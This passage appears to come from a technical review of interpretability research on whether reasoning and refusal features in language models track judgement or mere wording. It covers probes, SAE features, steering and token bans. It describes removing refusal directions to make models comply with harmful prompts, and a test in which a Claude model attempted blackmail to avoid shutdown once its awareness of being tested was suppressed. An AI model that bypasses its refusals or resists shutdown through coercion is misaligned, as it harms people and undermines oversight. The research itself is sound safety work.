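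Mean activations can also overstate how closely the altered passages resemble reasoning. In Gemma-3-12B at layer 22, insertion raised the mean from 417 to 550, close to the 558 measured on reasoning text. But a few very high values dominate these means. The median rose only from 26 to 69, less than half the 144 measured on reasoning text.

Because the comparison is with untouched text, any three inserted words might have had some effect. Inserting random words of similar frequency would be a useful control. A feature that responds to an inserted word may also detect more than the word itself. Opening words can shift a model towards reasoning, as the work on base models and "Okay" showed, so "wait" could activate a feature by changing how the model processes the text that follows. Token injection shows that a word is enough to raise the activation, which is also consistent with explanation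 (c), in which judgement and wording are coupled.

### Counterexamples for the remaining features

Ma and colleagues examined 248 of the context-dependent features from the main experiments. They gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro each feature's top tokens and some of the reasoning passages that activated it most. Gemini proposed what the feature might detect, then wrote two kinds of counterexample. A false positive is non-reasoning text that activates the feature to more than half of its maximum on reasoning text. A false negative is a paraphrase of a strongly activating passage that activates the feature to less than 5% of that maximum. The search for each feature stopped when Gemini had found three counterexamples of each kind, or after ten rounds.

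Feature 14872 in Gemma-3-4B is one of these. It was strongly active on a trace about dividing 17 sweets between two children, in which the model writes about what it needs to consider. Gemini generated the hypothesis that the feature detects first-person planning, with "I" near words such as "need" and "should". The feature was also strongly active on bookshelf assembly instructions that include "I first need to determine which board is the bottom piece". It stayed inactive on a paraphrase of the sweets problem that keeps the arithmetic ("17 over 2 makes 8, leaving 1 behind") but removes the first-person narration.

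None of the 248 features passed, and Gemini labelled 236 of them as confounds with high confidence. None of another 117 features from the last three models in the table passed either. Ma and colleagues report the number of search rounds for 153 features, and three quarters of these needed no more than two.

However, some of the counterexamples are debatable. Working out which board goes at the bottom by looking for pre-drilled holes is arguably simple reasoning, so the bookshelf text may not be a false positive. Some of the paraphrases also drop the process they are supposed to preserve. One passage plans which parts of an ethical question to examine, but its paraphrase asserts that the risks are greatest during data collection. A feature that detects deliberation should be less active on that paraphrase, which only states a conclusion.

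The standard is also very demanding, as Ma and colleagues acknowledge. With five attempts at each kind of counterexample per round, Gemini could find three failures even for a feature that is right in most cases. A positive control would show whether any feature can pass. For example, the researchers could run the search on a feature for a concrete topic such as bridges and check whether it stays active when a text describes a bridge without using the word.

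### Steering, limits and earlier claims

In a small additional test, Ma and colleagues added the directions of the top three candidate features to the hidden states of Gemma-3-12B, each at twice its maximum activation. On the competition problems of AIME 2024, accuracy fell from 26.7% to 20.0% with the first feature and 10.0% with the second, and did not change with the third. On the graduate-level science questions of GPQA, it fell from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3%, respectively. They call these results minimal changes or degradations, but 13.6% is far below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Adding the first feature therefore probably disrupted the model's output in general, so the drop is weak evidence about reasoning. They did not test whether removing a feature impairs reasoning.

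Ma and colleagues limit their conclusion to single features chosen by contrast. The model could still have a feature that responds partly to a cue and partly to reasoning, or it could represent reasoning across many features or nonlinearly.

These results bear on earlier claims about reasoning features, including those in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here* (Galichin et al., 2025). According to Ma and colleagues, Galichin and colleagues chose features that activate selectively on a list of reasoning words. This method favours features that detect the words themselves. Using the same SAE for the DeepSeek model, Ma and colleagues found that 77 of the top 100 features for mathematics and 59 of the top 100 for general questions responded to inserted tokens. None of the 40 others they examined passed. But they selected features by Cohen's d rather than from the original list, so they tested the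 SAE and the general approach, not the specific features Galichin and colleagues named. The features may still be useful for influencing a model, whatever they represent.

### A refusal probe that detects "As"

Refusals also have stock openings, which a probe can detect. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) put 784 factual questions to Qwen3-1.7B, a small chat model. The model answered 235 correctly and 402 wrongly, and refused the other 147. All the refusals were to questions about events after its training data ended. They concern missing knowledge, not harm, and Kazei did not test whether safety refusals work the same way. He also switched off the model's thinking mode, so there was no reasoning trace.

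A linear probe on the last token of the question distinguished upcoming refusals from upcoming wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.944. Kazei compared it with classifiers that used only simple features of the question, such as its words, length and domain. The probe was 7.4 percentage points more accurate than the best of these classifiers, and 9.6 points more accurate when he used only questions about events after the cutoff. The hidden state must therefore contain something about the coming refusal that these features do not capture. The first-token probes of Ri and colleagues lack this kind of control.

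Kazei then passed the probe's weights through the output matrix to see which tokens scored highest along the probe's direction. The top ten were all spelling or capitalisation variants of "as", and the eleventh was "there". Nearly all of the refusals begin with a phrase such as "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023". The probe therefore mostly detects the word the model is about to write. This analysis was not circular, as decoding a hidden state into its next word would be, because words about dates or doubt could have scored highest instead.

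The direction also depends on the method used to find it. Safety researchers usually compute a refusal direction as the difference between the mean hidden states of refusals and wrong answers. This direction lay at an angle of 63° to the probe's direction, and Kazei found that it also reflects the topic and date of the question.

He also added the probe's direction to the hidden state at the end of each of 30 questions that the model had answered wrongly. When the added vector was about 0.9 times the size of the hidden state, 97% of responses opened with a refusal word, but only 30% ended as refusals. Many began with "As of" and then gave an answer. Writing the opening into the response by hand, with the hidden state unchanged, also produced refusals about a third of the time. It appears that the direction controls the opening word and the text already written determines much of what follows.

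Part of the refusal signal did not correspond to upcoming words. An SAE feature linked to "Sorry" and "Oops" was active on 97% of the refusals, although the model did not write these words, and amplifying the feature did not produce them. Kazei interprets this and several other features as markers of a deferential style. Such a style is broader than a single word, but it is still different from a judgement about whether to answer.

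This finding does not apply directly to the first-token probes, because a reasoning model does not begin its refusal until hundreds of words later. It is more relevant to a probe at the end of the trace, like that of Yin and colleagues.

### The layer at which "sorry" appears

Refusals are worded very uniformly in harmful cases, too. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) found that 87 of 91 refusals by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on harmful prompts began with "I'm sorry, but I". They mainly aimed to preserve refusals when a model samples its words more randomly, but they also traced how the apology develops inside the network.

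For 17 of these refusals, they applied output-head decoding to the hidden state that produces "sorry", after each of the model's 28 blocks, or layers. "Sorry" was the top word in none of the 17 at block 18, in 14 at block 22, and in all 17 by block 23. They also tracked the word that starts the refusal itself, such as "cannot". In nine of ten examples, it first became the top word between blocks 19 and 27.

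Howard and colleagues warn that this does not identify the point at which the model decides to refuse. The method detects when a word becomes readable through the output matrix, and a decision could be present earlier in a form that the matrix does not map to "sorry". The model has also already written "I'm" by the time it produces "sorry", which makes an apology likely. Even if a decision did become visible at block 22 here, the model might have decided before it wrote its first word.

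They also report that a linear classifier on the hidden state at the last token of the prompt predicts refusal with an AUROC of 0.992 to 0.996 across seven models, and conclude that the refusal precedes its wording. But the model uses that same hidden state to write the first word of the response, so the classifier could be detecting the start of "I'm sorry, but I", much as Kazei's probe detects "As". Because the refusals open so uniformly, the decision and the phrase are almost impossible to separate.

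Another of their results suggests that simple word information is enough to sort harmful prompts by category fairly well. A classifier for ten categories of harm, such as violence and harassment, reached an average AUROC of 0.903 at block 0, the first block the researchers measured, and 0.937 at the best block. Most of the information the classifier needs is therefore available before the model has done much processing.

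Howard and colleagues incidentally tested paraphrase, because the model sometimes refused in different words when they sampled randomly at high temperature. An SAE feature in block 27 that is associated with refusal was active at 56% of the first four positions when the response repeated the usual opening, and at 26% when it opened with a different known refusal phrase. In the nine responses without any refusal opening, activity was close to zero, about 54 percentage points lower than in ordinary refusals. This feature seems to respond partly to the standard phrase and partly to something that other refusals share, a mix that Ma and colleagues could not exclude. However, the sampled phrases differ in more than wording, and some may express weaker refusals.

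### Why probes for malicious prompts fail on new data

Probes for malicious prompts have a similar problem. *False Sense of Security* tested probes trained on the last-layer hidden state at the end of the prompt in seven chat models. Accuracy was at least 98.8% on new examples from the training datasets, but only 0% to 43% on malicious prompts from two other datasets. Accuracy on unfamiliar benign prompts remained between 79% and 95%, so the probes classified most unfamiliar prompts as benign, including the malicious ones.

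One plausible explanation is the form of the prompts. Some of the malicious training prompts were questions, while the benign ones were instructions. A probe could then learn to separate questions from instructions and fail when harmful requests come as instructions.

The researchers tested the role of form more directly by having GPT-4o replace the harmful content of prompts while keeping their grammar. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes correctly classified only 8% to 37% of the altered prompts as benign. When GPT-4o then rewrote the harmless prompts in a different form, accuracy rose to 83% to 100%. The researchers conclude that the probes had learned patterns in how instructions are worded. Vocabulary also affected the probes, which wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions containing alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process.

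The recovery after rewriting is weaker evidence than it looks. These probes tend to classify unfamiliar prompts as benign, so they would label rewritten harmless prompts correctly even without detecting that the prompts are harmless. Rewriting harmful prompts would be a stricter test, because a probe that detects harm should still flag them.

The failures reflect what the probes learned, and the hidden states may contain more information. If every malicious training example shares a form, training does not require a probe to detect anything else. This could explain why the probes raise so many false alarms even though Zhao and colleagues found evidence that models can represent such questions as harmless. The hidden state may encode both the alarming word and the harmlessness of the request, while a probe trained on crude examples relies on the word. All of these experiments used prompts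 to chat models, so they do not show how probes behave on reasoning traces.

### Keyword lists as labels

Sometimes a study relies on wording to identify safe reasoning before anyone trains a probe. *RAPO*, the training method mentioned earlier, uses its keyword list to measure how much of a trace is safe reasoning. In an analysis of Qwen3-1.7B on harmful prompts without special attacks, sentences containing a keyword made up 36.8% of the tokens in traces that ended in refusal and 17.6% in traces that led to harmful answers. On the most complex attacks in another benchmark, the shares were 24.8% and 6.4%. The researchers take this as evidence that more safety reasoning leads to more refusals.

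But the list includes "cannot", "can't" and "should not", which models use to announce a refusal. Suppose two traces of 100 tokens each spend 20 tokens discussing a danger. One then ends with a 15-token sentence that begins "So I cannot help", and the other with one of the same length that begins "So I will explain". The first scores 35% and the second 20%. Part of the reported difference may therefore come from the refusal words in the list rather than from more reasoning about danger.

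The same problem can affect the search for features. Howard and colleagues selected their refusal features with a detector for known refusal phrases, including "I must emphasize". Features chosen this way are likely to be sensitive to those phrases. If an experimenter trained a probe for safe reasoning on sentences labelled by *RAPO*'s list, even a perfect score would show only that hidden states indicate whether a sentence contains a keyword from the list. This could be avoided if people labelled each sentence by its function, especially if some of the safe sentences contain no keyword and some of the unsafe ones do.

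### Token injection for safety features

A direct test would apply Ma and colleagues' method to a feature that researchers have labelled "caution" or "harm". The experimenter would find the words that activate the feature most, perhaps "illegal", "avoid" and "risk", and insert them into harmless traces. It is unclear whether anyone has run this exact test. *False Sense of Security* comes close by using harmless questions with alarming words, but it tests probes on prompts rather than features on traces. Howard and colleagues' reworded refusals involve SAE features, but the rewording arose by chance. Ma and colleagues mention earlier work in which SAE features for refusal also correlated with particular refusal phrases, and they recommend testing such features in the same way.

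Safety words are harder to use in these tests than "wait" because they carry meaning of their own. Inserting "illegal" into a recipe makes the text mention illegality, so a genuine safety feature might correctly activate. A better test would use natural sentences in which the words have nothing to do with danger, with phrases such as "avoid overmixing", "legal-size paper" or "risk a second helping".

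The experimenter could then test all four combinations of two factors, whether a trace concerns real harm and whether it contains safety words. Suppose the feature's average activation is 10 with both, 8 with harm alone, 3 with the words alone and 1 with neither. Harm adds 7 and the words add 2, so the feature mainly tracks harm. If the averages were 10, 2, 9 and 1 instead, harm would add 1 and the words would add 8. Inserting random words into harmless traces would show how much of the safety words' effect comes from the insertion itself.

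Token injection is less suitable for testing the safety peaks in *SafeWork-R1*, because those peaks occur in the hidden state just before a word. If an experimenter inserts "Avoid", the preceding hidden state may not make that word likely. The recipe test proposed earlier does not have this problem, because the model writes the safety words itself. An instruction to begin every tip with "Avoid" or "Remember" would make these words appear often enough.

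## Experiments that change hidden states

Inserting words into a text shows what can activate a signal, and a probe shows what information a hidden state contains. But a probe can score just as well on information that no later layer uses. To find out whether the model uses the information, researchers change the hidden state while the model runs and observe what it writes next. If the model starts answering requests that it used to refuse, the part they changed contributed to refusal.

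### Adding and removing a direction

Suppose hidden states have only three entries. The mean over requests that a model refuses is (4, 3, 1), and the mean over requests that it answers is (1, −1, 1). The difference is (3, 4, 0), which has a length of 5, so dividing by 5 gives a refusal direction of length 1, r̂ = (0.6, 0.8, 0). The padlock request produces the hidden state h = (2, 1, 5). Its component along the refusal direction is

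r̂·h = 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 + 0 × 5 = 2

To remove the direction, one subtracts this component:

h − 2r̂ = (0.8, −0.6, 5)

The component is now zero, and everything at right angles to r̂ is unchanged. To add the direction with a strength of 3, one computes

h + 3r̂ = (3.8, 3.4, 5)

This raises the component to 5, close to the average of 4.8 for refused requests.

Removing the direction r̂ tests whether the model needs it to refuse, and adding r̂ tests whether more of it is enough to cause a refusal. After removal, every hidden state has the same component along r̂, so later layers can't use that component to distinguish refused requests from answered ones.

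In this example, zero is close to the average for answered requests, −0.2. If the two averages were 14.8 and 9.8 instead, zero would be a value that never normally occurs in the model, and removing the direction could disrupt the model in ways unrelated to refusal. Adding a direction too strongly can also disrupt the model. A change in behaviour is therefore better evidence if the text stays coherent and random directions of the same size have less effect.

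### Removing refusal directions from reasoning models

According to earlier work, removing a single direction from a chat model's hidden states reliably disables refusal and barely affects other abilities. Yamaguchi and colleagues set out to extend that work by studying four reasoning models. Three are distilled, meaning they learned to imitate the outputs of a larger model. OpenAI trained the fourth, GPT-OSS-20B, to reason about safety policies in its trace.

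They computed two refusal directions for each model. For the end-of-prompt direction, they averaged hidden states over the template tokens between the request and the trace, and compared prompts the model consistently refused with prompts it consistently answered. For the trace direction, they averaged hidden states over all tokens of a trace, and compared traces that always led to refusal with traces that always led to compliance.

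A language model used the StrongREJECT rubric to score each answer from 0 (refusal) to 1 (specific and convincing compliance). The researchers count a prompt as refused if its average score is below 0.4. The table shows the share of 487 harmful or borderline prompts that were refused.

| Model | Unchanged | End-of-prompt direction removed | Trace direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 93.4% | 7.0% | 3.5% |
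| Qwen3-8B | 60.0% | 8.5% | 7.5% |
| DeepSeek version of Llama-8B | 38.7% | 10.1% | 0.4% |
| DeepSeek version of Qwen-7B | 29.8% | 4.1% | 3.9% |

Refusal fell sharply in all four models, so the directions overlap with something the models use when they refuse. The effect was less complete on 24 prompts that all four models normally refuse, where average scores ranged from 0.29 to 0.89 depending on the model and the direction. Some of the low averages reflect unfinished responses rather than refusals. With the end-of-prompt direction removed, GPT-OSS-20B failed to finish 40% of its responses to these prompts, and the researchers scored those as 0. Its average was 0.56, but the responses it finished must have averaged about 0.94.

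Yamaguchi and colleagues conclude that the method is less reliable in reasoning models than in chat models. They compare their results with published results from other models and prompts, so differences in testing could explain part of the gap.

Removing the trace direction also reduced performance on three sets of benign reasoning problems, typically by 5% to 30% in relative terms. A model that had solved 50% of the problems would then solve between 35% and 47.5%. Only two of the twelve comparisons showed no loss. The researchers suggest that refusal and general ability are partly entangled along this direction. But removing it might also have pushed hidden states outside their usual range, and the researchers describe no comparison with random directions that would distinguish the two explanations.

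The trace direction probably also reflects vocabulary. Refusing traces probably contain more safety words than complying ones, and an average over all their tokens will pick up these words along with any judgement. Removing the direction could make words such as "illegal" less likely, and a trace without them might lead to compliance. The end-of-prompt direction is less prone to this problem because the model has not yet written anything and the template is the same for every request, but it could still reflect how the requests are worded. The two directions generally have low cosine similarity, which Yamaguchi and colleagues take as a sign that several directions contribute to refusal.

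Their example outputs suggest that safety words can remain after refusal is removed. In several altered traces, the model still mentions that the request raises legal problems or that it should be careful, and then complies. In the GPT-OSS-20B examples, the model speculates about innocent purposes instead of stating, as it usually does, that policy forbids the request. These are a few selected examples, and nobody has counted safety words before and after removing refusal. But they fit the finding by Zhao and colleagues that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately, and they show that a trace can contain cautious wording without leading to a cautious answer.

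### Is refusal settled before the trace?

The removal experiments cannot establish when a model decides to refuse, because the researchers removed each direction throughout the prompt, the trace and the answer. Removing the end-of-prompt direction might have worked by changing the trace. The researchers instead used the comparison of fixed and new traces described earlier to conclude that models do not decide solely before the trace begins. On prompts where the outcome depended heavily on the trace, the opening sentence often determined the outcome in the DeepSeek version of Llama-8B, whereas in GPT-OSS-20B the outcome developed gradually.

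This seems to conflict with the first-token probe of Ri and colleagues. Both studies include Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. The results are compatible if the outcome depends on the trace for only a minority of prompts. A prompt whose answers split evenly between scores of 0 and 1 has a standard deviation of 0.5. The average across all prompts was 0.105 for Qwen3-8B and 0.045 for GPT-OSS-20B. If every prompt either always received the same score or split evenly, about 21% of prompts would split evenly for Qwen3-8B and 9% for GPT-OSS-20B. A first-token probe could be right about nearly all the others.

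Explanation (d), in which the judgement precedes the trace, may therefore hold for most prompts but not for borderline ones. Ri and colleagues chose difficult prompts, so their study could include a larger share of borderline cases. Consistent outcomes also do not prove an early decision because, as Yamaguchi and colleagues point out, a model could deliberate anew in every trace and always reach the same verdict. Changing hidden states only in the prompt, or only in the trace, would test more directly when the judgement is made.

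### Directions that bring about backtracking

Researchers can measure refusal without looking for any particular word in the trace. Self-reflective behaviour is harder to measure this way because the behaviour and the word usually occur together. When a model backtracks, it abandons its current approach and tries another, and it often writes "Wait" as it does so. A direction that seems to increase backtracking might change how the model reasons, or it might only make "Wait" more likely.

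In *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o label passages in traces for 500 reasoning tasks. To find a backtracking direction, they averaged hidden states over the passages labelled as backtracking, including the token just before each one, and subtracted the overall mean. On 50 new tasks in three DeepSeek models, adding this direction increased the share of text that GPT-4o labelled as backtracking, and subtracting it reduced that share.

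The researchers avoided early layers in which the directions closely resembled the input vectors of particular words. This makes a purely lexical effect less likely but does not rule it out, because the passages they averaged often begin with "Wait" and the direction can encode the word itself. They also chose layers by how much the direction changed next-token probabilities, which favours directions that change the next word. GPT-4o may also have treated "Wait" as a sign of backtracking, and the researchers acknowledge that it sometimes mislabelled passages. They do not report whether the altered models solved more or fewer problems. The results show that the direction controls how often a trace looks like backtracking, but give little evidence about whether the model searches for a solution differently.

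Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, addressed part of this problem by taking hidden states from 8 to 13 tokens before the backtracking began, usually near the start of the previous sentence. Directions computed from these states worked better than those computed at the backtracking itself. Using the same traces, the researchers computed one direction from the DeepSeek version of Llama-8B and another from its base model, Llama-3.1-8B. The two had a cosine similarity of about 0.74, and both induced backtracking in the reasoning model but not in the base model.

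Ward and colleagues tested the lexical explanation by applying the output matrix to the base model's direction. At layer 10, where steering worked best, the direction did not significantly raise the scores of "wait" or "but". Directions from later layers raised the scores of such words but steered less effectively. The researchers conclude that the layer-10 direction represents something more abstract than a word.

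However, their test covers only the direct path from the direction to the output. The model has 32 layers, and those after layer 10 could convert the direction into "Wait" without any change of strategy. The base model's failure to respond is also inconclusive, because that model might be unable to backtrack or might just not have learned to turn this signal into "Wait".

The researchers also measured success by wording, mainly counting how often the model wrote "wait" or "hmm". They compared sentences containing "wait" with GPT-4o's labels on 300 questions. GPT-4o labelled 63% of these sentences as backtracking without steering, but only 48% at the highest strength tested. For example, if steering raised the share of sentences with "wait" from 2% to 10%, the share that also had the backtracking label would rise from about 1.3% to 4.8%. Backtracking would still increase, but proportionally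 less than the word count. GPT-4o might also be too strict, because the researchers judged about 83% of the sentences with the keyword to be real backtracking.

The direction had a much larger effect than several controls, including directions for deduction and for setting up the problem. But random noise also made "Wait" noticeably more frequent, while the text apparently stayed coherent. Ward and colleagues don't explain this. Perhaps the model has learned to write "Wait" whenever its internal state is unusual, which would be a kind of error detection that doesn't depend on a specific error.

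The direction was a poor indicator of backtracking in unaltered traces because it was present in many contexts where the model did not backtrack and sometimes absent where it did. A signal can influence behaviour that it predicts poorly, as in the middle layers of the image models that count objects. Ward and colleagues suggest that the direction is one of several signals that jointly trigger backtracking. It is also possible that the effect depends on values that rarely occur naturally, since they found that moderate steering worked but weak steering did not.

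### Hidden states just before "Wait"

Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, looked for individual features that make "Wait" more or less likely. They used a crosscoder, a variant of the SAE that finds a shared set of features for two models, in this case the DeepSeek version of Llama-8B and its base model. For each of 32,768 features, they estimated the effect on M, the total probability of "Wait" and its variants as the next token:

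m_j = M − M(with feature j set to 0)

If the probability of "Wait" is 0.30 and would be 0.22 without feature j, the feature contributes 0.08. The researchers kept the 50 features that promoted "Wait" most and the 50 that suppressed it most. All 100 were therefore chosen for their effect on one word, which leaves open whether they do anything else.

Many of the features that promote "Wait" seem to do nothing else. Amplifying them quickly led to strings such as "WaitWait", and steering in the opposite direction made the word disappear. Troitskii and colleagues think these features contribute directly to the token, but could not tell whether the features also trigger any reasoning pattern.

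The suppressing features were more varied, and amplifying them made the model propose starting over, express uncertainty or recall loosely related facts. The researchers interpret these as changes in reasoning, but their examples all come from one problem, finding three primes that add up to 100. In the uncertainty example, the model repeats "I don't know" many times without raising any particular doubt. When it proposes starting over, it keeps repeating the proposal and hardly makes a new attempt. A feature that promotes a stock phrase could produce the same text.

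One of the promoting features, number 31748, is a better candidate. When it was amplified, the model produced an argument that one of the primes had to be 2 and ended its search, whereas reversing it produced a question about whether there might be another solution. Both continuations fit the problem, so more than one phrase seems to have changed.

The researchers also tested four features on 100 competition problems, amplifying each during the first 100 tokens. Accuracy without steering was 81%.

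| Feature | Behaviour in the example | Accuracy | Change in median length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 188 | Uncertainty | 84% | +28% |
| 744 | Starting over | 81% | +39% |
| 25929 | Recalling facts | 79% | +21% |
| 31748 | Concluding | 61% | +45% |

With 100 problems, differences of two or three points could easily be due to chance. The three suppressing features made responses longer without clearly affecting accuracy, which might mean that they added reflective wording but little useful reasoning. The model could also have recovered once the steering stopped. Feature 31748 clearly affected performance, but it made responses longer, which is odd if it leads the model to conclude, as supposed. Its effect may depend on the problem, or strong amplification may be disruptive in itself.

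Of the three studies, the one by Troitskii and colleagues comes closest to separating effects on the word from effects on the reasoning. They found that some features mostly affect the word. None of the studies tested safety words. In a similar experiment, researchers could look for features that promote "Avoid" and check whether they change which information the answer contains or only how many warnings it has.

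### Words a model could say but has not said

The lexical explanation, (b), would be less plausible if the model used a representation of a word that it was not about to write. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, report many such cases in Anthropic's Claude models. They developed a refinement of the logit lens called the Jacobian lens. For each layer ℓ, they compute

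J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

The derivative measures how much a small change in the hidden state at position t would alter the last-layer state at the same position or a later one, t′. E averages this derivative over positions in 1,000 texts. Multiplying a hidden state by J_ℓ and then applying the output matrix gives a score for every word. The highest-scoring words are the ones the state would make the model more likely to output, now or later, on average across contexts.

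In one example, the model has to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" scores highly in the middle layers, although it appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the component for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 similar questions, such swaps produced the answer that matched the swapped-in word in 54% to 70% of cases, depending on the model.

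To check whether these word-linked components matter more than others, the researchers also found directions for the intermediate concepts without using the lens. They split each direction into a word-linked part, which combines a few word vectors, and a remainder. The word-linked part made up only about 10% to 15% of the direction's variance, but swapping it changed the answer in 61% of cases. Swapping the remainder changed the answer in 28% of cases, and in only 6% when the researchers held the word-linked components at their original values. The remainder therefore seems to affect the answer largely by reactivating the word-linked part.

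The "spider" example shows that a representation linked to a word can be a step towards a conclusion, whereas explanation (b) treats a representation of "illegal" as preparation for writing the word. A judgement that the padlock request might be illegal could also be represented this way and affect the answer without appearing in the trace. Gurnee and colleagues report that safety concerns appear in the lens while a trained model is still reading the user's message, which would fit explanation (d).

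In the last few layers, however, the lens mostly shows the next word, and the intermediate concepts fade. The information peaks in mathematics come from last-layer hidden states, and *SafeWork-R1* cites the same method. If its model resembles Claude in this respect, the method tests for a safety judgement in the layers where wording is most dominant.

However, reading a word from the lens does not show that the model uses it. Gurnee and colleagues gave a model passages in Spanish and exchanged "Spanish" for "French" in its hidden states. When they asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the answer changed from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when they asked the model to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, even though "Spanish" was visible in the lens. They conclude that routine processing can bypass these representations. A well-practised refusal might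 bypass them too, in which case a safety word could appear in the lens without influencing the refusal.

Their experiment closest to safety reasoning used a test in which an AI assistant learns that an executive is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, and in 71% of them it wrote that the situation was a test. When the researchers removed the components for words such as "fake" and "fictional", this share fell to 3%, and the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs.

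The drop from 71% to 3% is unsurprising, since the researchers had removed the directions for those words. The change in behaviour is more informative, but it could also have come from the altered text, because the model may have reasoned differently without a written statement that the situation was a test. The unaltered runs allow a rough check. In about 52 of them, the model did not write that it was in a test, and it still never attempted blackmail. At the rate in the altered runs, there would have been about four attempts. This hints that unwritten recognition of the test had some effect, though the runs without such a statement may have come mainly from versions of the scenario in which blackmail was unlikely anyway.

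Another experiment suggests that training a model's wording can also change what it represents internally. Researchers trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour improved even without interruptions, and words such as "ethical" and "honest" appeared in the lens. Removing these representations largely reversed the improvement. This supports explanation (c) and makes it less natural to treat judgement and wording as strict alternatives.

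Applying these findings to reasoning models requires some caution. The lens also shows words the model will say later, so "illegal" could appear while the model reads the prompt because the trace will soon contain it. In a rhyming couplet, for example, the lens showed the planned rhyme "fight" before the model had written the line. A model that writes out its reasoning may also have less need for unwritten steps. Removing the strongest word-linked components harmed performance on grade-school mathematics much less when the model wrote out its reasoning than when it answered directly.

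A test on safety words would have to rule out the possibility that a hidden state affects the answer only through the words the model writes. An experimenter could strengthen the representation of "illegal" while a reasoning model reads a harmless request, and prevent the model from writing that word or any close synonym. If the answer still became more cautious, the representation would be doing more than making the word likely to appear. If the answer became more cautious only when the model could write "illegal", the written word would be the more likely cause.

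## Experiments that change or resample the visible reasoning

Researchers can also change or resample the text of a model's trace instead of editing its hidden states. They can stop the model from writing certain words, make it answer several times from the same partial trace, or insert a sentence of their own. These experiments show whether the text affects the answer, but they don't show on their own whether the text reflects an internal judgement.

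### Banning "Wait"

Qian and colleagues set the probability of thinking tokens to zero while reasoning models solved mathematics problems. Suppose a model would write "Wait" with a probability of 0.6, "So" with 0.3 and "The" with 0.1. If it can't write "Wait", it writes "So" and continues from there. Accuracy dropped considerably as the researchers banned more thinking tokens, but banning the same number of other tokens, chosen at random, made little difference.

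Banning random tokens may be too weak a control. The vocabularies of these models have more than 100,000 tokens, most of which never appear in a mathematics solution, so banning a random handful would usually make no difference. Banning words as common as "So" would be a fairer comparison. The researchers' list of fifteen thinking tokens also includes "I", "If" and "To". If they banned these as well, part of the drop may only reflect how hard it is to write without them.

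The drop was also uneven, and accuracy sometimes recovered as the ban grew. Qian and colleagues noticed that a model that could not write "Wait" might write "But wait" instead. "Wait" and "wait" are different tokens, so a ban on one leaves the other available. The tendency to reconsider therefore doesn't depend on one token. It could come from a judgement that something is wrong, or from a learned habit of hesitating there that several stock phrases can express. A ban on safety words would have the same problem, since a model that can't write "Avoid" can write "Don't".

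In *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?*, Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They banned eight expressions ("wait", "hmm", "hold on", "okay", "alternatively", "maybe", "but" and "however") in the DeepSeek version of Qwen-1.5B, a very small reasoning model. The table shows accuracy in percent and average length in tokens on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Accuracy, unchanged | Accuracy, words banned | Length, unchanged | Length, words banned |
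|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 79.2 | 77.7 | 3,760 | 2,547 |
| OlympiadBench | 43.0 | 43.8 | 5,992 | 4,081 |
| Minerva | 29.3 | 27.7 | 4,821 | 2,392 |
| AIME 2024 | 21.8 | 20.1 | 7,410 | 5,694 |
| AMC | 55.4 | 57.2 | 5,812 | 3,956 |
| AIME 2025 | 20.4 | 18.8 | 7,277 | 5,053 |

Ding and colleagues report that with the ban, average accuracy rose from 43.9 to 44.0 and responses became 30.6% shorter. However, the scores in the table average 41.5 without the ban and 40.9 with it, a loss of 0.6 points. They don't explain the discrepancy. The effect is small either way, and they conclude that thinking tokens are not necessary for effective reasoning.

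The result depends on a limit of 8,192 tokens per response. On the two AIME benchmarks, unchanged responses averaged more than 7,200 tokens, so many of them must have reached the limit before giving an answer. The limit favors shorter responses and could therefore hide a loss in reasoning quality.

The error analysis provides weak evidence of such a loss. According to Ding and colleagues, the ban reduced failures due to excessive reflection and truncation from 86% to 37%. If these figures are shares of all errors on MATH500, then other errors rose from about 3% of the problems to 14%. Some of these errors are probably on problems that the model could never solve, where it now gives a wrong answer before reaching the length limit. Others may be on problems where rechecking would have helped. A rerun with a much higher limit could distinguish the two.

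Ding and colleagues also found that incorrect responses contain twice as many thinking tokens as correct ones. This is weak evidence that these tokens cause errors, because hard problems lead to both more hesitation and more errors.

In another experiment, more relevant to learned wording, they took 100 responses that did not contain "wait", inserted the word once, and measured how likely the model was to write it over the next 20 positions. The probability rose about a hundredfold, though it may still have been low, since the rise could have been from 0.01% to 1%. Nothing in the problem had changed, so the inserted word itself made the model more likely to write it again. A trace full of "wait" may therefore partly reflect its own earlier wording rather than newly discovered mistakes.

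*Neural Chain-of-Thought Search* (Ling, Huang and colleagues, 2026) later tested a similar ban, called NoWait, as one of several methods compared with its own. The tests used four benchmarks and a limit of 4,096 tokens. With NoWait, the DeepSeek version of Qwen-1.5B kept the same average accuracy and wrote 17.2% fewer tokens. The 7-billion-parameter version gained 1.4 points in accuracy and wrote 13.7% fewer tokens. Most of that gain comes from AMC23, where the 5-point improvement amounts to two problems. The low limit again favours short responses, so these results support Ding and colleagues only for models working under a tight token limit.

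Thinking tokens may be useful when the model has a larger token budget. Besides banning these tokens, Qian and colleagues tried appending one to a finished response and letting the model continue. For the same total number of tokens, this improved accuracy on GSM8K and MATH500. On the harder AIME24 problems, it did slightly worse at some lengths and better only above 6,144 tokens. They did not try appending an ordinary word, so the benefit may come from the extra text more than from the word that starts it.

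### Opening words and the next step

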